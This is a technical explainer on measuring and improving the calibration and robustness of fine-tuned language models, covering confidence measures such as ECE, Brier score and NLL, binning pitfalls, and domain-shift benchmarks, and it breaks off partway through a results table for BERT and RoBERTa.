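# Calibration and robustness of fine-tuned language models under domain shift and input noise: measurement and regularisation

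## What do calibration and robustness mean for a fine-tuned language model?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on a large body of general text (pretraining) and then adapt it to one job with a much smaller set of labelled examples (fine-tuning). The job might be sorting reviews into positive and negative, or answering multiple-choice questions. For each input, the fine-tuned model produces an answer and a probability for that answer.

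A fine-tuned language model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. It is robust if it stays accurate when the inputs change, because they come from a new source, contain typing errors, or come from someone who wants the model to fail. A user may need to know about both properties, but accuracy on a standard test set, the share of answers that are right, measures neither. A fine-tuned model can lack both, making more mistakes on unfamiliar text while its probabilities stay as high as before.

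### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining needs no human labels because the answers come from the text itself. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (Jukić, 2025) describes the two usual training tasks. Encoder models learn by masked prediction, filling in hidden tokens (words or fragments of words) from the text on both sides. Decoder-only models learn by next-token prediction, using only the text that comes before each token.

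Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained BERT, the best-known encoder, on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, training it to predict a random 15% of the tokens. RoBERTa keeps BERT's design but was pretrained for longer on more text. OPT, Llama and Qwen are families of decoder-only models, most of them much larger than BERT. The standard BERT has 110 million parameters (adjustable weights), while the smallest Llama 2 has 7 billion.

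To turn BERT into a classifier, Devlin and colleagues added a single new layer, the classification head. Every input starts with a special marker, for which the network's last layer holds a vector of 768 numbers. The head multiplies this vector by a matrix with one row per label, producing a score for each label. Training then adjusts the head and all the pretrained weights together. In a decoder-only model, only the last token's vector can reflect the whole input, so Jukić places the head there. A language model can also classify without a head. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, gave Llama 2 a multiple-choice question as text and read off its scores for A, B, C and D as the next token.

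Adjusting billions of weights takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the common way around this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the pretrained weights and trained a small correction to them. Where a layer originally multiplies its input x by a matrix W₀, the adapted layer computes

h = W₀x + BAx,

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide, so that their product has the same shape as W₀ but a low rank r. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and r is 8, the correction has about 65,000 trainable numbers, against 16.8 million in W₀. B starts at zero, so training sets out from exactly the pretrained model.

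Training far fewer parameters seems to reduce accuracy very little, if at all. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million parameters of RoBERTa-base and reached an average score of 87.2, against 86.4 for full fine-tuning of all 125 million. One task accounts for the whole difference, so it is safer to treat the two methods as equal.

### Confidence, calibration and overconfidence

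The scores that come out of the last layer are called logits. They can be any numbers, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. With logits z₁ to z_K for K labels, the probability of label k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The model's answer is the label with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability.

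Under the usual definition, given in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), a model is perfectly calibrated if answers with confidence p are right with probability p, for every p between 0 and 1. For example, the model should get 70 of every 100 answers with confidence 0.7 right (Desai and Durrett, 2020, *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*). No real model meets this definition exactly. The main measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

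Overconfidence is miscalibration in which confidence exceeds accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) measures it as average confidence minus accuracy over a set of questions. The models in that study had an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points. The models wrote out these confidences when asked, and they may differ from the softmax probabilities that most work on fine-tuned classifiers measures.

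A model can be more accurate than another but worse calibrated. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions. Model A gives every answer with 99% confidence and gets 90% right, so it makes 100 errors when its confidence implies only 10. Model B gives every answer with 70% confidence and gets 70% right, so it makes 300 errors, as its confidence implies.

Whether this matters depends on how the user acts on the confidence scores. If acting on a right answer gains 1 unit and acting on a wrong one loses 20, acting is worthwhile only above about 95% confidence. A user who trusts A's 99% confidence acts every time and expects to gain 0.79 units per question, but loses 1.1 on average because A is right only 90% of the time. A user who trusts B never acts and loses nothing. Lowering A's stated confidence to 90% would make it calibrated without changing any of its answers. B is already calibrated,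 but it is right only 70% of the time, and because it gives every answer the same confidence, the user can't tell which ones are more likely to be wrong.

### Robustness and the three kinds of changed input

A model is robust to the extent that it keeps its accuracy when its inputs change. It may be robust to one kind of change and not another. For example, a developer might fine-tune a classifier on film reviews and give it the review "The plot drags, but the two leads are a joy to watch", which a human reader would mark as positive.

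- **Domain shift** keeps the task and the labels but takes the text from another source, genre or level of difficulty: "The motor is loud, but this blender has crushed ice every morning for a year."
- **Input noise** damages the text without any aim of fooling the model: "The plto drags, but teh two leads are a joy to wacth."
- **Adversarial input** is text that someone has written or edited to make the model err, while the correct label stays the same for a human reader: "The plot drags, but the two leads are a pleasure to behold", where an attacker's program tried one synonym after another until the classifier's answer flipped to negative.

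The adversarial sentence looks cleaner than the noisy one, but the main difference is how each was chosen. Noise tests estimate how a model performs on a typical damaged input, whereas an attacker searches for the worst input within an allowed set of edits. Good results on typos are therefore weak evidence of robustness to attacks.

Unseen-class inputs, which belong to none of a classifier's classes, are easy to confuse with domain shift. A recipe fed to the review classifier is neither a positive nor a negative review, so the best the classifier can do is report low confidence. Many papers use "out-of-distribution" for both cases. Yang and colleagues use it for exam questions from subjects outside the fine-tuning data, where one of the options is still right. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses it for images that belong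 to none of the classifier's categories.

Robustness and calibration are separate properties for a fine-tuned language model too. If accuracy falls from 90% on film reviews to 70% on blender reviews, the model is not robust to that shift. If its confidence also falls from 90% to 70%, it is still calibrated, and the lower confidence warns users to expect more errors. The shift is dangerous when confidence stays at 90%, because users then get no such warning.

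### Why cross-entropy training breeds overconfidence

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the training examples. The loss for one example is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so it is zero only at p = 1.

Suppose that the network already classifies a training example correctly, and multiply all its logits by the same number s, greater than 1. The largest logit remains the largest, so the answer does not change. The confidence does. With the logits 2, 1 and 0 from above:

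| s | Logits | Confidence | Loss if the top label is correct | Loss if the second label is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 86.7% | 0.14 | 2.14 |
| 3 | 6, 3, 0 | 95.0% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

When the top label is correct, scaling up the logits always reduces the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the scale factor s is the probability-weighted average of the original logits minus the logit of the correct label. The correct label has the largest logit, and an average of unequal numbers is below the largest of them, so the slope is negative however large s is. Once the network classifies its whole training set correctly, further training can therefore still reduce the loss just by scaling up the logits.

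Wei and colleagues, who made this argument, observed the effect in an image classifier. The average size of the logits kept growing during training, for images of unseen classes as well as familiar ones.

The last column of the table shows that the same inflation raises the loss on misclassified test examples, and there will always be some. Mukhoti and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, found that the average test loss of image classifiers rose late in training, and that misclassified examples accounted for the entire rise. Accuracy alone may not reveal the problem. In one image network that Guo and colleagues trained, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose.

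*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out that minimising cross-entropy matches a model's predictions to the distribution of the data, which should produce calibrated probabilities when the training data represent the task well. Guo and colleagues cite the same result. It is mathematically sound, but it concerns the average over the true distribution, and fine-tuning works with a finite sample. If 30% of readers would call a certain review negative, the ideal prediction is 70% positive. But the training set usually contains that review once, with one label, and the prediction that fits best gives that label a probability of 100%. A large, flexible network can learn such labels one by one, especially if it passes over a small dataset many times.

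On this account, overconfidence should be worst where fine-tuning data are scarce, and the results mostly fit. In 2020, Desai and Durrett fine-tuned BERT on SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, and measured an ECE of only 2.5 points at 90% accuracy on test data from the same source. Yang and colleagues worked mainly with sets of fewer than 10,000 examples. After 5,000 training steps with LoRA, their Llama 2 model was 66.3% accurate on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with an ECE of 31.0 points. Its average test loss was 3.28, much worse than the 1.39 it would have scored by giving each of four options a probability of 25%, even though two thirds of its answers were right. The two studies used different models and tasks, but Yang and colleagues also compared small and medium training sets for Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. After the same number of steps,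 the ECE was 31.2 points with the small set and 23.0 with the medium one.

Fine-tuning also worsens calibration in newer models. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge and found that calibration was best at an early checkpoint and then deteriorated, while accuracy improved only marginally. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, identify small fine-tuning sets as a source of miscalibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests in general, also leaves models worse calibrated than their pretrained versions. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports the same in every language tested, including languages that the tuning data probably lacked.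 It is less clear that growing logits explain the instruction-tuning results, since general assistants often go through training stages with other objectives.

### Regularisers

If the trouble is that training fits its examples too closely, one remedy is a brake. A regulariser is anything added to fine-tuning that limits how the model fits its training data. Often it is an extra term in the loss, so that training minimises

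cross-entropy + λR,

where R is a penalty on something undesirable, such as large weights, and λ sets how hard the brake presses. A regulariser can also alter the labels, so that the target is no longer 100%, or constrain the weights directly.

The badly overconfident Llama 2 model above was fine-tuned with LoRA, even though LoRA constrains the weights. The low rank restricts the directions in which the weights can move but not how far they can go, so the logits can still grow.

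The best regularisation strength for accuracy may not be the best for calibration. Guo and colleagues varied weight decay, a regulariser that pulls all weights towards zero, in a 110-layer image network. Accuracy was highest at a moderate setting, but calibration kept improving well beyond it, so a developer who tuned for accuracy alone would have chosen too little weight decay for the best calibration.

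## How is calibration error measured?

A single prediction can't show whether a model is calibrated, because an answer given with 70% confidence can be right or wrong under perfect calibration. Calibration measures therefore pool many predictions, and most of their problems come from how the predictions are pooled. Other scores are computed for each prediction separately, but they mix calibration with accuracy.

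### Reliability diagrams and ECE

The usual method sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, such as ten bins of width 0.1, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy, which is the share of answers in the bin that are right. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for every bin. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident.

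ECE reduces the diagram to one number. If bin m holds nₘ of the n answers, with average confidence confₘ and accuracy accₘ, then

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |accₘ − confₘ|.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and uses only three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 85 | 0.85 | 10 points |
| 0.75 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 5 points |
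| 0.55 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | −5 points |

The model's ECE is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.5 points. The model is slightly underconfident in its least confident answers, and ECE counts that as error too. Some papers also report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 10 points here. Guo and colleagues recommend it for high-risk uses.

A reliability diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds. In Desai and Durrett's diagrams for BERT and RoBERTa, the bins with the lowest confidence have an accuracy of zero because hardly any predictions fell into them. Such bins barely affect ECE, but a single one can determine the maximum calibration error.

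ECE normally covers only the label that the model chose. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, distinguishes this from class-wise calibration, which checks the probabilities of each label separately, and from full multiclass calibration, which checks them jointly. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give the example of a diagnostic system that assigns 50% to a benign tumour and 10% to an aggressive cancer. A doctor also needs the 10% to be right, but ordinary ECE does not measure whether it is.

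### The Brier score, NLL and proper scoring rules

The Brier score and NLL need no bins. For a model's chosen answers, let cᵢ be the confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The top-label Brier score is

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²,

which comes to 0.181 in the example. NLL is the cross-entropy loss again, averaged over the test data. With pᵢ for the probability of the correct label,

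NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ.

In a two-label task, a wrong answer with 95% confidence leaves 5% for the correct label, so the example's NLL is −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.00.

Published Brier scores follow several conventions. The original sums the squared errors for all labels, so it ranges from 0 to 2 and would be 0.362 here. According to Lane, modern authors usually divide by the number of labels, which brings a two-label score back to 0.181.

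Both scores are proper. As Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, define it, a loss is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss. To check this for the Brier score, suppose that an answer is right with probability q and the model reports confidence c. The expected score is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the (c − q)² term of the expected squared error depends on the reported confidence c, and it is smallest at c = q. The mean absolute error, |c − y|, generally lacks this property because its expected value, q(1 − c) + (1 − q)c, is linear in c. With q = 0.7, it falls from 0.7 at c = 0 to 0.3 at c = 1, so a report of 100% minimises it. Selecting models by absolute error would therefore favour overconfidence.

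The same algebra splits the Brier score into two parts. If all the answers in a group share one confidence, the group's accuracy takes the place of q, and

Brier = Σₘ (nₘ/n)(confₘ − accₘ)² + Σₘ (nₘ/n) accₘ(1 − accₘ).

The first sum is the calibration part, which is 0.006 in the example. The second is the refinement part, which is 0.175. Refinement is low when the confidence levels separate answers that are nearly always right from answers that are nearly always wrong. Relabelling the three confidence levels as 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60 would remove the calibration part without changing any answers. Berta and colleagues note that every proper score splits in this way. For the example's NLL, the calibration part is 0.038 and the refinement part is 0.529. Because refinement makes up most of both scores, a fine-tuning method can improve its Brier score or NLL while its calibration gets worse.

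The decomposition is harder to compute for a real network because its confidences are nearly all different. When each group holds only one answer, its accuracy is 0 or 1, and the whole score counts as calibration error. Lane therefore considers the decomposition less useful for algorithms than for human forecasters, who tend to give round numbers. To apply it to a softmax classifier, researchers must bin the predictions or fit a smooth curve to them.

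NLL penalises confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.01%, that example adds 9.2 to the NLL sum, and a probability of zero makes the NLL infinite. A single example can add at most 1 to the top-label Brier sum. Lane points out that a few wrongly labelled test examples can therefore distort NLL badly. The heavy penalty is useful if the user is worried about confident errors and the test labels are reliable.

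### A constant prediction can look well calibrated

A model that gives every answer the same confidence can be calibrated, like model B in the previous section. If 80% of the reviews in a test set are positive, a classifier that answers "positive" with 80% confidence regardless of the text has an ECE of zero. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which is better than the 0.181 of the model in the worked example, even though that model varies its confidence.

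Expected calibration error (ECE) gives a perfect score to a constant classifier whose confidence equals its accuracy, just as it does to a model that predicts every label correctly with certainty. One fault that *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) lists is that ECE is not a proper scoring rule. A regulariser that set all of a model's confidences to its average accuracy would achieve an excellent ECE. Reports of lower ECE are therefore more convincing when they also include accuracy and a proper score.

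The Brier score does register the lost information, but only in comparison with other models on the same test set. Lane describes a three-part version of the split,

score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where reliability is the calibration part, uncertainty is the score of a constant forecast at the base rate, and resolution is the improvement from telling cases apart. In the worked example, 151 of 200 answers are right, so a constant 75.5% would score 0.185. The model's three confidence levels improve on that by only 0.004. On an easier or less balanced test set the constant forecast would score better to begin with. A Brier score that rises from film reviews to blender reviews may thus reflect harder examples, with no change in calibration.

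### How bins distort the result

Merging the two lower bins of the example gives one bin with 100 answers, an average confidence of 0.67 and an accuracy of 0.66. Overconfidence in one of the original bins cancels underconfidence in the other, so a gap of 1 point replaces two gaps of 5 points. ECE falls from 7.5 to 5.5 points, although the model has not changed.

Kumar and colleagues proved that the binned calibration error never exceeds the true calibration error. For any set of bins, there is a data distribution on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They also found that binning underestimated the error of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With 15 bins, the classifier's calibration error (a root-mean-square version of ECE) was about 2 points. Finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

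Equal-width bins are particularly crude for neural networks, because most predictions have high confidence and fall into one or two bins. Adaptive ECE sets the boundaries so that each bin holds the same number of predictions, which makes the bins narrower where predictions are concentrated. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, found that equal-count bins gave more stable rankings of methods as the number of bins changed. Their version averages over the probabilities of all labels, but later papers often apply equal-count bins only to the probability of the chosen label, so two figures for "adaptive" error may measure different things.

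The two kinds of bin can give conflicting results for fine-tuned language models. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on two sets of science questions, ARC-Challenge and SciQ, and used 20 bins for both measures. The table gives the results for ordinary fine-tuning and three alternatives. IB-EDL trains the model to estimate how uncertain its own probabilities are, MIT-A trains on blended examples, and label smoothing softens the target labels.

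| Method | ARC-Challenge: ECE | ARC-Challenge: adaptive ECE | SciQ: ECE | SciQ: adaptive ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.24 | 17.12 | 6.42 | 6.10 |
| Label smoothing | 15.23 | 15.54 | 3.16 | 5.61 |
| MIT-A | 6.52 | 7.10 | 4.47 | 4.33 |
| IB-EDL | 3.98 | 9.98 | 2.31 | 5.91 |

IB-EDL has the lowest ECE of the four methods on both datasets. However, its adaptive ECE is higher than MIT-A's on both, and only slightly lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning on SciQ.

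The likely cause is that opposite errors cancel within a bin. If a method puts most confidences in a narrow range, one wide bin may hold both questions that the model nearly always gets right and questions that it often gets wrong. The bin's average confidence can then match its average accuracy while being too low for the first group and too high for the second. Narrower bins separate the two groups.

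The measures give almost the same results for models with ordinary fine-tuning. This is expected when a model is overconfident in every bin, because no gaps can cancel and ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy however the bins are drawn. ECE is therefore most dependable for badly overconfident models and least dependable for models that a regulariser has partly corrected, which are the ones researchers most want to compare.

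The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Nixon and colleagues compared two versions of a correction that replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin on held-out data. One version pooled all labels, and the other treated each label separately. For an ImageNet classifier, each version had the lower error on the measure that matched its construction. Ordinary ECE was 1.5 points with pooling and 8.3 without, while the error computed label by label was 18.1 points with pooling and 15.6 without.

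### Small test sets inflate ECE

Using more bins reduces cancellation but leaves fewer answers in each bin, which makes each bin's accuracy noisier. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 60 answers at 75% confidence will get 45 right on average, but it will often get 42 or 48. Because ECE takes absolute values, these chance deviations add up across bins instead of averaging out. With the confidences and the 200 answers of the worked example, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 3.5 points. With 20,000 answers, it would be about 0.35 points.

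Cancellation within bins lowers a binned estimate of calibration error and sampling noise raises it, so the estimate's net error depends on the model, the bins and the size of the test set. This explains why Kumar and colleagues warn that binned estimates are too low, while Berta and colleagues warn that they tend to be too high.

The ARC-Challenge test set has 1,172 questions, so each of the 20 equal-count bins holds about 59. For a calibrated model with 81% accuracy, about what the fine-tuned models reached, sampling noise alone could produce an adaptive ECE of up to about 4 points. An adaptive ECE of 9.98 is therefore clearly a sign of miscalibration, but a result near 4 may be indistinguishable from that of a calibrated model on a test set this size.

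One remedy is to subtract the expected noise. Kumar and colleagues studied a debiased estimator from meteorology, which works with squared gaps:

Σₘ (nₘ/n) × [(confₘ − accₘ)² − accₘ(1 − accₘ)/(nₘ − 1)].

The subtracted term estimates how large the squared gap would be by chance. In the worked example, the correction lowers the result from 0.0063 to 0.0033, so roughly half of the apparent calibration error could be noise. In the two smaller bins, the correction exceeds the squared gap. The number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of bins for the ordinary estimator, but only with the square root of the number of bins for the debiased one.

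### Estimates without bins

Other estimators don't use bins. Smooth ECE, as Berta and colleagues describe it, replaces them with a weighted average over neighbouring confidences and chooses the width of the neighbourhood automatically. This way, a small change in confidence can't move a prediction from one bin to another.

Berta and colleagues' own method, V-ECE, estimates calibration error from how much correcting a model's probabilities lowers a suitably chosen loss. It fits a function that changes only these probabilities on part of the test data, measures the reduction in loss on the rest, and repeats this with other parts held out. The best possible function would lower the loss by the full calibration error, and any other lowers it by less, so the estimate is never too high on average. On tasks built so that the true error was known, V-ECE was among the most accurate of 17 estimators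 with two labels and the most accurate of five with more than two.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, propose rankECE, which compares neighbours. After sorting n two-label predictions by their probability c for one of the labels, with y equal to 1 when that label is correct, it computes

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − cᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ₊₁).

If the model is calibrated, each factor averages zero, and so does the product. If the probabilities in some region are 10 points too high, both factors average −0.1 there and the product averages 0.01, the squared error. Multiplying factors from two separate examples avoids the label noise that squaring a single factor would include. In experiments that included Amazon and Yelp reviews, the measure was closer to the true squared error than binned estimates were. It is not directly comparable with ECE because it is on a squared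 scale.

Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem that, for any estimator of calibration error and any number of test examples, some distribution of data makes the estimate wrong on average by a fixed amount. This is because accuracy could jump up and down between almost identical confidences, and a finite sample would miss it. Their guarantee for rankECE therefore assumes that miscalibration does not fluctuate too much as confidence changes, which seems reasonable for ordinary classifiers.

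Most papers on fine-tuned language models still report binned ECE. Readers can reasonably trust large differences in ECE, and treat differences of a percentage point or two on small test sets as ties unless a second measure gives the same ranking.

### Measures of ranking and error detection

Some users need confidence only to decide which answers to check by hand. They need wrong answers to have lower confidence than right ones, even if the confidence values themselves are inaccurate. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the worked example AUROC is 0.64, and it would not change if the confidence levels were relabelled as 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60,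 which removes all the calibration error. Researchers also use AUROC to evaluate the detection of inputs from unseen classes.

A risk-coverage curve shows a model's error rate when it answers only the questions on which it is most confident. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among them. The example model has a risk of 15% at 50% coverage, 21% at 80% and 24.5% at full coverage. The curve depends on accuracy as well as on how well confidence ranks the answers, so a more accurate model can have a better curve even if its confidence is less informative.

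Neither measure penalises a model that gives 85% confidence to inputs it should know nothing about, as long as it gives 90% to the rest. Kong, Jiang and colleagues designed NBAUCC (normalised bounded area under the calibration curve) for this case in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). They flag every input whose confidence is below a threshold τ as a suspected error or unseen-class input, then compute the F1 score of these flags. F1 is high only if the flags catch most of the problem cases and raise few false alarms. NBAUCC is the average F1 over 50 evenly spaced thresholds up to a chosen limit, usually 0.5.

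Kong and colleagues compare two models that both assign 90% and 95% confidence to two familiar inputs. For two inputs from unseen classes, one model assigns 80% and 85%, and the other assigns 10% and 15%. AUROC is 1 for both models because each gives the familiar inputs higher confidence than the unseen-class inputs. With a limit of 0.5, NBAUCC is 0 for the overconfident model and 0.773 for the other.

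With an upper threshold limit of 0.5, NBAUCC can't distinguish between models on tasks with two labels. The chosen label always has a probability of at least 50%, so no threshold below 0.5 can flag anything and every model scores zero. The datasets that Kong and colleagues used for fine-tuning had between 8 and 134 labels. NBAUCC also favours low confidence on errors, which is a different aim from calibration. A calibrated model should make some errors at 70% or 80% confidence, but with a limit of 0.5 these don't add to its score.

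### Reading confidence from decoder-only models

All of these measures take a confidence as given. BERT has one obvious source, its classification head. Decoder-only models offer at least four:

- **A classification head.** It works as in BERT, and the probabilities cover exactly the task's labels.
- **Answer-option tokens.** The next-token probabilities of the option letters serve as label probabilities. Xie and colleagues read Llama 3 in this way, as Yang and colleagues did Llama 2.
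- **Length-averaged answer likelihood.** The model scores the full text of each candidate answer, averaging the log-probabilities of its tokens, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
- **A stated percentage.** The prompt asks the model to write down how confident it is.

Different ways of computing a model's confidence can give different values, and even different answers, for the same question. Suppose the next-token probabilities are 60% for "B", 20% for the other three options together and 20% for words that are not options. The confidence in B is 60% without rescaling, but 75% if the option probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%. Fine-tuning on option letters usually leaves little probability for other words, so the choice of whether to rescale matters most for the untuned model and can distort a comparison of calibration before and after fine-tuning.

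Averaging over length has a larger effect. For example, suppose one candidate answer is a single token with probability 0.2, and another is four tokens with probability 0.5 each. The full probability of the longer answer is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, so the short answer gets 76% of the total. After averaging, the scores correspond to 0.2 and 0.5 per token, and the longer answer gets 71%. Averaging removes the penalty on long answers, but the result is no longer the probability that the model assigns to the text.

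A stated percentage is the only one of the four that a user can get from a system that reveals only its text. The model generates the percentage as text, and fine-tuning on labels alone does not train it directly. It often covers only the chosen answer, which is enough to compute ECE and the top-label Brier score but not the usual NLL for several labels.

ECE values are therefore comparable only if the source of confidence, the bins and the test set are the same. Desai and Durrett measured an ECE of 1.9 points for RoBERTa on SNLI in 2020, using a classification head and 10 bins. Xie and colleagues measured 17.2 points for Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge in 2026, using option tokens and 20 bins on a much smaller set of harder questions. The difference between these values does not show that newer models are worse calibrated. Comparing methods within either study is much safer because these choices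 stay fixed.

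## How is domain shift tested, and how do fine-tuned models fare?

The standard test uses two datasets for the same task, each from a different domain. Researchers fine-tune a model on the first dataset, then test it without further training on held-out examples from that dataset and on examples from the other. If the model learned from the new domain before the test, the problem would be domain adaptation instead.

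Fine-tuned models usually become less accurate and less well calibrated in these tests, but the size of the loss varies greatly between pairs of training and test datasets. Part of the loss often occurs because the test questions are harder, and would remain even if the domain stayed the same.

### Common dataset pairs

| Fine-tuning set | Shifted test set | Task | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
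| SNLI | MNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Image captions to ten genres of speech and writing |
| QQP | TwitterPPDB | Decide whether two texts mean the same | Questions on the website Quora to tweets |
| SWAG | HellaSWAG | Choose the most plausible of four continuations | Wrong continuations that exploit pretrained models' biases |
| SST-2 or IMDb | The other of the two | Classify film reviews as positive or negative | Short expert reviews to long amateur ones, or the reverse |
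| SQuAD | MRQA sets such as NewsQA and SearchQA | Find the answer to a question in a passage | Wikipedia to news articles and search results |
| ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Answer school science questions | Harder questions |
| OpenBookQA | ARC, and college subjects from MMLU | Answer multiple-choice science questions | School level to college level |

MRQA is a collection of question-answering datasets in a common format, and MMLU is a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects.

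The pairs differ in both the kind and the size of the shift. SST-2 and IMDb both contain film reviews. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge differ much more in difficulty than in source. HellaSWAG is partly adversarial, because its creators selected wrong continuations that models misclassified as correct.

### What BOSS, GLUE-X and WILDS select for

Three suites combine many such tests, each with its own rule for choosing datasets. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, built BOSS, which has one fine-tuning set and three shifted test sets for each of five tasks. They selected for a large and varied fine-tuning set, test sets from dissimilar sources, and large drops in performance. To measure similarity, they converted every text into a vector, averaged the vectors in each dataset and compared the averages. SST and IMDb, a popular pair, score 84.6 out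 of a maximum of 100, which Yuan and colleagues consider too similar for a rigorous test.

They then fine-tuned T5, a model with both an encoder and a decoder, to label Amazon reviews as positive, neutral or negative. The model was 90.9% accurate on Amazon, 92.7% on IMDb and 89.3% on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. Its accuracy was only 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, which includes sentences that people wrote to fool a model. Similarity to the Amazon data predicted accuracy poorly. DynaSent has a higher similarity score than Yelp (57.3 against 49.2), but the model was 42 points less accurate on it.

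*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the training sets of the GLUE collection and adds 15 test datasets, chosen to have the same types of labels. Across 21 pretrained models, the average score was about 20% lower on these datasets than on GLUE itself. The best model scored 74.6, compared with 81.3 for people who had seen only instructions and a few examples from the original datasets.

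WILDS selects for realism. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, worked with specialists in each field to find shifts that occur in practice and cause large drops. They also required training data from several labelled domains, so that a method has a chance of learning what stays constant. Three of the ten datasets contain text or code:

- **Amazon** tests star ratings on reviewers who are absent from the training data. The score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so a good average cannot hide poor results for some people.
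- **CivilComments** tests the detection of toxic comments and reports the result for the worst-served demographic group. All the groups appear in training, so this is a test of uneven performance within one domain.
- **Py150** tests code completion on software projects that are absent from the training data.

BOSS and WILDS both over-represent shifts that lower performance, so their average drop overstates the effect of a typical shift. Koh and colleagues also examined Amazon reviews across product categories and years, and Yelp reviews across users and years, but left these out of WILDS because performance hardly fell.

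### Why unseen-class inputs need a separate test

Under domain shift, one of the model's labels is still correct, so a calibrated model's confidence should match its accuracy. If an input belongs to a class the model wasn't trained on, the model should spread its probability evenly across the labels, because none is correct.

ECE is of little use for inputs from unseen classes. A classifier with two labels always has at least 50% confidence in its answer, and all its answers to these inputs are wrong, so its ECE on them is at least 50 points even when it gives both labels equal probability. Researchers instead measure how well confidence separates these inputs from ordinary ones.

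In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned classifiers on SST-2, a set of film reviews, then gave them newsgroup posts, image captions and other texts that were not film reviews. They set a confidence threshold that flagged 95% of these other texts and measured the share of real reviews it also flagged. This false alarm rate averaged 33% for BERT-base and 43% for RoBERTa. For an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, it was 92%, close to the 95% expected by chance.

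RoBERTa was worse than BERT-base here, although it was more accurate on IMDb reviews after the same fine-tuning (92.8% against 87.5%). The two goals can conflict, because a model that reported low confidence on everything unlike SST-2 would be good at detecting unseen-class inputs but badly underconfident on the IMDb reviews it classifies correctly.

### How calibration changes in BERT and RoBERTa

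Desai and Durrett ran the first three pairs in the table in 2020. They fine-tuned each model five times with different random starts and averaged the results. For comparison they included ESIM, a smaller network without language-model pretraining. These are the results without any regulariser or later correction:

| Pair | Model | Accuracy, original → shifted (%) | ECE, original → shifted (points) |
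|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | ESIM | 88.3 → 60.9 | 1.33 → 12.78 |
| | BERT | 90.0 → 73.5 | 2.54 → 7.03 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.2 → 78.8 | 1.93 → 3.62 |
| QQP → TwitterPPDB | ESIM | 87.8 → 84.0 | 3.65 → 8.38 |
| | BERT | 90.3 → 87.6 | 2.71 → 8.51 |
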